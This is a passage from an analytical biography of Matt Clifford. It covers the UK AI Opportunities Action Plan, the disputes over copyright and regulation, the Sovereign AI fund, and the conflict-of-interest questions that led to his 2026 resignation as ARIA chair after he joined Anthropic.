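Clifford wanted the planned National Data Library to make at least five valuable public datasets available for AI. He also suggested offering data and computing time together to attract researchers and start-ups. DSIT answered all six recommendations about the library with the same promise to "explore" them. By January 2026 the government had given the library over £100 million. It had also committed, with the research charity Wellcome, up to £600 million to a health data service, which had only just found a chief executive.

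He proposed a method for public services called "Scan > Pilot > Scale". Officials would look for promising uses of AI, test them quickly with small sums, and then spend central money on spreading the ones that worked. Controls would become stricter as the sums grew.

Ministers' best result was in the NHS, where AI now helps to read a third of chest X-rays, or 2.4 million scans. The fund that paid for this was older than the plan, and Clifford had cited it as an example to follow. Newer tools were still used on a small scale. Minute, for example, which writes up meetings, supported 1,000 officials in 22 local authorities.

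In *Learning digital procurement's hard lessons*, Sanchez-Graells compared the plan with a National Audit Office report on how government deals with technology suppliers, and warned of pitfalls in speeding up adoption. In May 2026 the department told MPs that it had moved the date for one recommendation on AI in government from January to autumn, according to Beyond the Vote (2026), a website that summarises parliamentary documents.

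### Regulators and safety

The UK leaves most AI regulation to existing bodies, such as those for medicines and finance. Clifford wanted to keep this system and give the regulators more money and expertise. He suggested that, if they still blocked useful products, a central body could license trials, override the rules for a sector and take on liability for the risks. A year later, ministers had only issued a call for evidence on a similar scheme, the AI Growth Lab. *In UK’s plan for AI-fueled growth, real progress on regulation is hard* (Hersey, 2026) found that the government had made the least progress on this part of the plan.

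Clifford saw benefits in some regulation. In September 2025, he told the Commons science committee that open banking rules, which let customers share their account data with other firms, had made Britain's new online banks possible. He added that badly designed rules could crush innovation.

He also wanted ministers to expand the AI Safety Institute and explain quickly how they would regulate frontier AI. The government agreed, promised to consult on legislation, and said it intended to give the institute a basis in law. The institute received £240 million in the 2025 spending review and had tested 30 frontier models by January 2026, but it still had no basis in law. Ministers did not mention one in their progress report, and Hersey wrote in February that they had no plans for dedicated AI legislation.

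Safety had a much smaller place in the plan than in Clifford's public statements of 2023, and he did not repeat his warnings about biological weapons and cyber attacks. This was mostly because his brief had changed. The terms of reference did not mention safety, although Kyle did speak of "safe adoption" in UK Parliament's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2024). Clifford's interest in growth also predated the Labour government. In March 2023, he was already discussing public computing power and government purchases from AI companies. In an article published days before the summit, he argued that British leadership on safety was attracting talent and investment, so he already saw the two aims as compatible.

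His impatience with caution seems to have grown. He had called for global regulation in 2023, but in the plan he wrote that any new rules should protect the trust and collaboration the institute had built, which rested on companies' voluntary cooperation. A later post on the Science and Media Museum blog quotes him complaining of "understandable paranoia about what might go wrong" in government.

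The plan also barely covers everyday harms. Clifford mentioned the interests of marginalised groups once and did not discuss biased decisions by AI systems. He accepted that AI would replace some jobs and recommended retraining. At London Tech Week in June 2025, he said it was unhelpful to talk about AI making all jobs obsolete, according to Tech.eu's *AI job apocalypse not “helpful framing”, says UK prime minister’s AI adviser* (2025). The government later set up a unit to study AI's effects on work, which suggests it thought the plan had given the subject too little attention.

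### Copyright

The fiercest dispute was over text and data mining, in which computers copy and analyse large amounts of material. Companies train language models this way, often on copyrighted books, journalism and music. EU law allows commercial text and data mining unless the rights holder opts out, while the UK's narrower exception covers only non-commercial research. Clifford asked ministers to make the British rules at least as competitive as the EU's, arguing that uncertainty was holding back AI companies and the creative industries.

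The government had already published its consultation on 17 December 2024, as Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm, noted. Musicians, publishers and other rights holders objected that companies would profit from their work without paying for it. Beeban Kidron, a film director and member of the House of Lords, accused ministers of listening to people who stood to gain from the change, according to Kobie, in *Who is Matt Clifford?*

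Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, raised this with Clifford in September 2025. He answered that he became adviser after the consultation had gone out and "had no part in the drafting". This is consistent with the dates, as he took up the post nearly four weeks later. But he had led the work on a plan that recommended reforming the same rules, and his answer doesn't address that wider influence on the policy.

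He then told her that no company was training large language models in the UK, because of the country's existing copyright rules. Onwurah pointed out that companies were training on British material anyway. Clifford replied that Parliament could tighten the law, but would then have to claim authority over training that happened abroad. He thought the UK had to be realistic and see how the American court cases turned out.

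This was a serious practical point, but Clifford offered no evidence that copyright was what kept training out of the UK. Expensive electricity and the location of companies' data centres could also explain it. If British law cannot be applied to training abroad, loosening it might bring some training to the UK but would not get British authors paid. Kit Malthouse, another MP on the committee, objected that AI companies could not keep protecting their own software while ignoring other people's rights. The government's progress report of January 2026 did not mention reform of these rules.

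### From "AI taker" to the Sovereign AI fund

One idea in the plan also appeared in an earlier interview and in a public fund. In *UK government should have intervened in DeepMind, says EF's Matt Clifford* (Warnock, 2023), Clifford asked whether a country would be "an AI taker or an AI maker". He was talking about the EU and was concerned about values. He said AI models are not neutral, so a country that only regulates them ends up with the values of whoever built them. He credited Ian Hogarth's essay *AI Nationalism* with the related point that no country can opt out of AI.

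At that time he did not want the state to build a rival to OpenAI, because the best researchers could earn millions a year and he could imagine critical headlines if the government paid such salaries. He preferred to spend public money on alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, because the market provided too little of it. He also regretted that the government had not helped DeepMind, the London AI company that Google bought in 2014, to stay independent.

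He answered that question in the plan, writing that "we must be an AI maker, not just an AI taker". He argued that the UK needed "national champions" at the frontier and that the market alone would not fund a new challenger. His final recommendation was a unit called UK Sovereign AI, which would invest in companies, form joint ventures and help firms get computing power, data and foreign staff. In return, the UK would get a share of the profits and influence over how frontier AI was governed. He compared this approach to Japanese and Singaporean industrial policy in the 1960s. The plan gave the state a much larger role than he had suggested in 2023.

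Ministers initially promised most of this support but did not mention investment. In UK Parliament's *Publication of the AI Opportunities Action Plan and the Government Response* (2025), Kyle said the new team would be as agile as the taskforce that had bought Covid vaccines. By January 2026 the government had set aside up to £500 million for the Sovereign AI Unit, and it planned to start the unit's next phase in April under James Wise, a partner at the venture capital firm Balderton. The unit had already given £8 million to OpenBind, which is building a dataset for drug discovery, and expanded a fellowship run by ARIA and the investor Pillar VC. Clifford's proposal had brought money to a scheme run partly by the agency he chaired, although the available records do not suggest that he chose it.

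The fund is too small to create a British OpenAI. The UK's top AI companies had already raised over £20 billion in private capital, according to City AM's *‘Ambition and delivery are not aligned’* (2026). Ministers also lowered their aim from the champions at the frontier that Clifford had written of to companies that led in "critical parts of the AI value chain". Liz Kendall, who had replaced Kyle, said that the UK should not try to outrun the United States or China on data centres, according to The Stack's *Gov AI action plan turns one, what have they done so far?* The new aim is more realistic, but it leaves the UK reliant on other countries for the most capable models.

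The plan did not promise independence from American companies. Clifford wanted the UK to be the best "state partner" for companies building frontier AI, most of which are American, and he listed DeepMind among "local AI winners" even though Google owns it. He argued that the state could manage this dependence while owning only a small part of the country's computing power, provided it used several hardware suppliers and had a stake in some of the companies that matter. But a minority stake gives a government little control over a foreign company, as critics would argue more forcefully after Clifford joined one.

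### The adviser post

Ministers appointed Clifford directly as the Prime Minister's AI Opportunities Adviser, an unpaid post, according to Parallel Parliament's *Matt Clifford* (2025). He reported to Starmer and Kyle. The UK government's *Appointment of Matt Clifford CBE as the AI Opportunities Adviser* describes his job as advising ministers on how to carry out the plan, with a team from Downing Street and DSIT. The Kennedy Trust's *Harnessing the power of AI* adds that he would be an ambassador to leading AI companies and advise on sovereign AI. None of these descriptions mentions a budget or any power over departments. His influence came from advising the ministers who were deciding what to do with his recommendations.

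His terms of appointment set detailed conditions on his interests in companies working mainly on AI, digital skills or computing infrastructure:

- He could not make new investments in them, help decide whether to buy or sell stakes, or change the size of his holdings without written permission.
- He had to stay out of public procurement decisions.
- He had to try to sell his shares in Faculty for no more than they were worth when he signed. DSIT recorded the sale as complete by 24 February 2025.
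- While in the post and for ten weeks afterwards, he could not advise Entrepreneur First on investments. DSIT's most senior official could lift this rule if he held no commercially valuable secrets.

These rules dealt well with the risk that he would trade on inside knowledge. They did less to address the risk that his advice would raise the value of shares he already owned, because he kept almost all of them. The terms required him to recuse himself from any matter in which he had a financial interest. He had stakes across the AI sector, so applying this rule strictly would have ruled out much of the job, and DSIT did not publish how it interpreted the rule. The conditions also began only after he had written the plan.

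DSIT wrote that it did not expect his posts at ARIA or the AI Safety Institute to conflict with the new one, and asked him to report any conflict that arose. ARIA's *Register of Board, Committee Member + Programme Directors Interests* (2025) listed the adviser post but left out personal shareholdings, which members disclosed only to the agency.

In January 2025, Democracy for Sale reported in *Starmer’s top AI advisor did not declare role at Hakluyt* that Clifford had sat on the advisory board of Hakluyt Capital while writing the plan, and that the role was missing from the government's register. Varun Chandra, Starmer's business adviser, had created the firm, which ran a £40 million AI investment fund. Clifford said the role was unpaid and that he had attended no meetings and given no advice on AI companies. He stepped down after the journalists began asking questions.

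The register also omitted a stake of about 12% in Accurx, which sells messaging and booking software to the NHS. Entrepreneur First held the stake for Clifford and other investors. He said he had never worked on health policy related to the company's business. Democracy for Sale understood that he had told DSIT about these interests and that the department had not published them. If so, the department was mainly responsible for the lack of transparency, and the public still could not judge whether the arrangements worked.

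In March, Democracy for Sale reported that Entrepreneur First's chief operating officer sat on the board of the Startup Coalition, a lobby group that supported the copyright changes, and that Entrepreneur First had stakes in at least eight companies involved in the group. Clifford had cited the coalition's manifesto in his plan, in a passage on visas. The coalition replied that representing start-ups to ministers was its job. One industry source thought entrepreneurs should be involved, but objected to the government letting one investor write the policy and then accepting all of it on the day of publication.

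Clifford's appointment was due to run until January 2026. In June 2025 he announced that he would leave at the end of July for personal reasons, according to The Guardian's *Keir Starmer’s AI tsar to step down after six months in role* (2025). Starmer replaced him in August with Jade Leung, the AI Security Institute's chief technology officer. Her brief, set out in 10 Downing Street's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025), was broader and included preparing the country for the effects of transformative AI as well as its benefits. Clifford remained chair of ARIA.

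## 2026: the Anthropic job and the resignation from ARIA

When Clifford left Downing Street in July 2025, his first term at ARIA still had a year to run. Ministers reappointed him that September for four more years, long before officials heard about the Anthropic job. ARIA's *Annual Report + Accounts 2025–26* gives 14 August 2030 as the end of his second term.

The government learned on 31 July 2026 that Clifford intended to take a job at Anthropic, according to a letter from the science minister, Chris McDonald (2026). His second term as ARIA's chair was due to begin on 15 August, so ministers had two weeks to reconsider it, and the law allowed them to remove the chair on almost any grounds. Officials instead looked for conditions that would let him do both jobs. In August they agreed a set of mitigations with the department's interim permanent secretary, its most senior civil servant.

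The job became public on 2 September, the day after Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without testing by the AI Security Institute. Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, wrote to the government on 4 September to object. Clifford decided on 6 September to resign and announced it the next day. *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (Jones, 2026) reported that Jonathan Reynolds, the business and science secretary, had asked him to stay until 6 November so that the government could look for a replacement. McDonald answered Onwurah on 18 September.

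Clifford seems to have left on time. On 1 December, ARIA's *Our team* page did not list him or any other chair, although it also left out Strive Masiyiwa, a board member whose term runs until 2030. The government does not appear to have named a successor.

ARIA had also moved to a new sponsor department that summer. Parallel Parliament shows DSIT still answering parliamentary questions about ARIA on 5 June, but by September ARIA named its sponsor as the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST). The officials who assessed Clifford's conflict of interest therefore worked in a new department under a temporary head. McDonald did not blame the reorganisation, but he asked the officials to consider how BIST could handle such conflicts better.

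### What the job involved

Clifford became Anthropic's managing director of international affairs, leading its work with governments outside North America. According to The Stack, he would report to Tino Cuéllar, the chief global affairs officer, in a policy team of 70. Clifford said that people everywhere wanted "real agency" over how AI was built and used, and that Anthropic took this seriously. Onwurah called the job a "global lobbying role".

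Clifford probably had time for both posts. Chemistry World's *Aria chair steps aside after conflict of interest concerns over role at Anthropic* describes the new job as full-time, but the government had originally advertised the ARIA chair at about one day a week, according to Parallel Parliament. ARIA paid him between £25,000 and £30,000 in 2025–26. The difficulty was that Anthropic was hiring him to manage relations with governments outside North America, including the British government, which had appointed him to ARIA. As chair, he was also the board's normal link to the minister.

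Clifford did not choose ARIA's projects, so he could not simply direct a grant to Anthropic or away from a competitor. But the board agrees the agency's annual plan, and in 2025–26 its main subjects included budgets, ARIA's commercial model and the use of AI in research. The chair also sets the chief executive's objectives, which help determine her performance pay. An interest in Anthropic could influence ARIA's priorities through any of these without affecting a particular award.

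The chair's access to information was a more direct problem. A chair can learn which young companies have promising technology, which are short of money and what ARIA plans to fund next. This could help a large AI company decide whom to hire, buy or compete with. Darling (2026), in *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI Strategy*, noted that Anthropic had been buying start-ups, including the biotech company Coefficient Bio for a reported $400 million.

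ARIA also held a commercial licence with Anthropic, as it did with other AI providers, according to a report by the technology publication Sifted cited in The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*. Even if Clifford never discussed the licence, outsiders could reasonably wonder whether ARIA would treat its chair's employer like any other supplier.

ARIA did not regard work for an AI company as disqualifying in itself. Max Jaderberg, a board member, is president of Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind advises ARIA. Neither chairs the board, however, and Jaderberg's company does not employ him to deal with governments.

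### The two sets of mitigations

McDonald only summarised the August mitigations but listed the conditions for the transition in full, so some of what looks new in the second set may have been in place from the start.

| Subject | August | Transition to 6 November |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | Recusal from decisions that could be considered to benefit Anthropic | Recusal from discussions as well as decisions, if they could influence the AI sector in ways that give Anthropic a disproportionate benefit, even indirectly |
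| Information | Safeguards against using what he learned at ARIA to help Anthropic | The same, plus confidentiality for sensitive government information and a duty on ARIA to control what it shared |
| Partnerships | Not mentioned | No new partnerships between ARIA and Anthropic, and recusal from any papers about possible ones |
| Use of the post | Not mentioned | No use of the chair to support Anthropic's interests, fundraising or public profile, or appearance of doing so |
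| Anthropic's public positions | Not mentioned | Clifford to consider whether they conflicted with his duties and raise any concerns |
| Checks | Officials kept the arrangements under review | ARIA to report to BIST every fortnight, and its chief executive to brief the whole board |

The ban on partnerships was the most important addition because it restricted ARIA as well as Clifford. It did little harm in two months, but over a four-year term it would have stopped the agency from partnering with Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers, because of its chair's other job. Without the ban, every agreement with Anthropic would have raised the same suspicion. This is a strong reason to think the August arrangement could not have lasted, even if Clifford had followed it perfectly.

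The later conditions were not stricter in every respect. Suppose ARIA's board was discussing a programme on AI assurance, meaning methods for checking that AI systems are safe and work as their developers claim. The results would help every developer of frontier AI. Under the August rule as McDonald summarised it, Clifford would probably have had to withdraw, because the programme could benefit Anthropic. Under the transition rule he could probably have stayed, because a benefit shared equally with OpenAI and Google would not be disproportionate.

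In practice, companies might not benefit equally. A company whose models already did well on the new checks would gain more than one whose models failed them, and nobody could be sure in advance which company would gain more. Officials would have had to judge what was disproportionate before the research produced any results.

Other conditions would have mattered more to such a programme. If its researchers had needed special access to Anthropic's models, ARIA could not have agreed a partnership to provide it before 6 November. They might still have used the models under the existing licence, which McDonald did not mention. Early knowledge of the programme's aims would have been of little use to Anthropic, since ARIA publishes its programme theses for comment. But the applicants' confidential plans could have been valuable.

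Kathleen Fisher, the chief executive, would have approved the programme. Clifford could recuse himself from the board's discussion of it, but he would still set her objectives. None of the published conditions addressed this. It hardly mattered for two months, but it would have needed to be resolved if he had stayed until 2030.

### Why he resigned

*UK research agency chair to step down amid concerns over Anthropic role* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that Anthropic had insisted the new role would not conflict with ARIA. ARIA's spokesperson told Sifted that BIST had formally reviewed the arrangement and agreed robust mitigations. Anthropic added that Clifford had no part in, or access to, ARIA's commercial discussions with the company. ARIA's executives handled those discussions behind an "ethical wall", a barrier that keeps information from someone with a conflicting interest, and used outside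 lawyers.

This defence has some force. It fits the way ARIA normally works, and The Next Web noted that nobody had accused Clifford of doing anything improper. But an ethical wall around ARIA's dealings with Anthropic does not cover what he learns as chair about other companies, or his access to ministers. The August mitigations dealt with information about other companies in general terms, but McDonald's summary of them did not cover access to ministers.

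Clifford said he was leaving so that his new job would not distract from ARIA's work. The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out. According to Tom Darling, Clifford told him on X that no one had asked him to resign.

These accounts are compatible. A select committee cannot dismiss the chair of a public body, and Onwurah did not demand Clifford's resignation in her letter. But he had planned to keep both jobs, with the department's agreement. He changed his mind two days after she published a serious objection, and only the criticism was new. Very probably, he made the decision himself but would not have made it then if nobody had complained.

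### The objections

In the House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Onwurah objected to Clifford holding both posts, not to anything he had done. ARIA invests public money in research, much of it related to AI, and she thought it was a "clear conflict of interest" for someone senior at an AI company to chair the agency. She welcomed his resignation but said "important questions remain".

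Beeban Kidron, who had opposed the copyright changes in Clifford's plan, also welcomed it. She told The Guardian that rebuilding trust required a clear line between the interests of technology companies and those of citizens. Tom Brake of the campaign group Unlock Democracy argued that if an adviser takes detailed knowledge of AI policy to a company soon after leaving, the government may find it harder to argue for caution later. His point applies to Clifford's work in Downing Street as much as to ARIA.

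Darling's openDemocracy article was about sovereign AI, the aim of giving the UK some control over the AI it depends on. The British companies the Sovereign AI fund was meant to support would now compete for government contracts against an American company whose chief representative abroad knew most of the senior people in Whitehall. Darling thought it especially unfair that Clifford had made these contacts while he was meant to be promoting British firms.

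He also cited a Democracy for Sale finding that an eighth of ARIA's research funding over two years had gone to American technology firms and venture capital groups. This is compatible with the government's figure of more than 80% for teams based in the UK, because an eighth would fit within the remainder and an American firm can also have a team in Britain.

Darling was right about the information, although he wrote that Clifford would have access to it for another six months and the transition lasted only two. His charge that Clifford had switched sides is less convincing. The plan had also called for the UK to become the best "state partner" for frontier AI companies, so working for one was consistent with at least half of Clifford's argument. Some British companies also benefit from Anthropic's business. Nscale, the developer of the delayed site in Essex, signed a $45 billion computing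 deal with Anthropic in August, according to The Next Web.

The Startup Coalition, which lobbies for start-ups, was pleased with the appointment. Dom Hallas, who runs it, joked that the appointment continued Anthropic's run as the most "British-coded" of the major labs. Darling took this as a sign that the industry was content for Britain to be an outpost of American technology, but it could equally mean that start-ups expected to sell to Anthropic or build on its models. Hallas was not a neutral judge, given Entrepreneur First's links with the coalition, and companies building rival models may have felt differently.

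### Rules on jobs after government

The conflict at ARIA arose because Clifford would hold two posts at once. His earlier work as the Prime Minister's adviser raised a separate question, because the UK restricts some people who leave government for jobs in business. The Business Appointment Rules cover former ministers and Crown servants, including civil servants and special advisers, and are meant to stop them from using inside information or contacts to give a new employer an unfair advantage.

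It is unclear whether these rules applied to Clifford. Ministers had appointed him directly to an unpaid post, and he was not a minister or a conventional civil servant. McDonald did not mention the rules in his letter. The ten-week limit on Clifford's advice to Entrepreneur First had ended in October 2025 and did not apply to a job at Anthropic. He left Downing Street about 13 months before that job was announced.

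Rishi Sunak's appointment shows what the rules can require. The former Prime Minister became a part-time senior adviser to Anthropic 14 months after leaving office, a similar gap. In the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments' *Business appointment application* (2025), the body that then advised former ministers on new jobs set these conditions for two years from his last day in office:

- He could not lobby the UK government or its arm's-length bodies for Anthropic, or use his contacts to help it win business.
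- He could not start any contact with them on the company's behalf.
- He could not advise Anthropic on bids or contracts connected with the UK government's work.
- He had to limit his advice to strategy, economics and geopolitics, and avoid matters that conflicted with his time as Prime Minister.

A permanent ban on using privileged information also applied. Sunak had described his role as internal, like a think tank, and said he would give his pay to charity. Anthropic promised that other senior staff would deal with the UK government.

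Clifford took the kind of job that Sunak had to avoid. The committee concluded that any contact Sunak initiated with the government for Anthropic would inevitably look like lobbying. A similar ban on Clifford would have lasted until the end of July 2027. He could still have worked with other countries, but Anthropic would have needed someone else to approach the British government, including ARIA.

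There were good reasons to treat Sunak more strictly than Clifford. Sunak had been responsible for the whole government and had seen secrets on almost every subject, while Clifford could only advise. But the committee also thought that Sunak's knowledge had become less useful with time and a change of government. That applied less to Clifford, because in September 2026 Labour was still in power and still carrying out the plan he had written, although Starmer was no longer Prime Minister. Clifford's knowledge was narrower than Sunak's but probably more useful to an AI company.

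The published mitigations covered Clifford's duties as chair. During the transition, they barred him from using the post to promote Anthropic, but McDonald did not mention any limit on him lobbying ministers in his role as an Anthropic executive during or after that period.

### What the minister left unanswered

Onwurah had asked the government four questions about ARIA. McDonald gave fairly full answers to two of them, on protecting ARIA's independence and its confidential information. Asked how officials had assessed the conflict, he said that they had followed the code of conduct for board members of public bodies, but he did not include the assessment. He did not directly answer the last question, whether a conflict could ever be too serious for recusal and require a change of role, although Clifford's resignation had just made it the most important.

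McDonald's letter appears to be the last published correspondence on the subject, and the committee does not seem to have taken the matter further by early December. McDonald left the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, to reply separately to Onwurah's questions about AI safety.

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had discussed a related problem a year earlier, at a hearing on 3 September 2025. *Work of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency* (2025) records that Ilan Gur, sitting beside Clifford, admitted that ARIA's rules on programme directors joining organisations they had funded were still "in development". Gur did not know whether the board, which Clifford chaired, would approve them at its next meeting.

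The planned rules would apply from a director's first talks with a possible employer. That is a good standard for a chair too, since someone hoping for a job has a reason to please the company before signing a contract. McDonald gave the date when officials learned that Clifford intended to join Anthropic, but did not say when the talks had begun, whether anyone at ARIA knew about them, or whether Clifford had stayed out of relevant discussions in the meantime.
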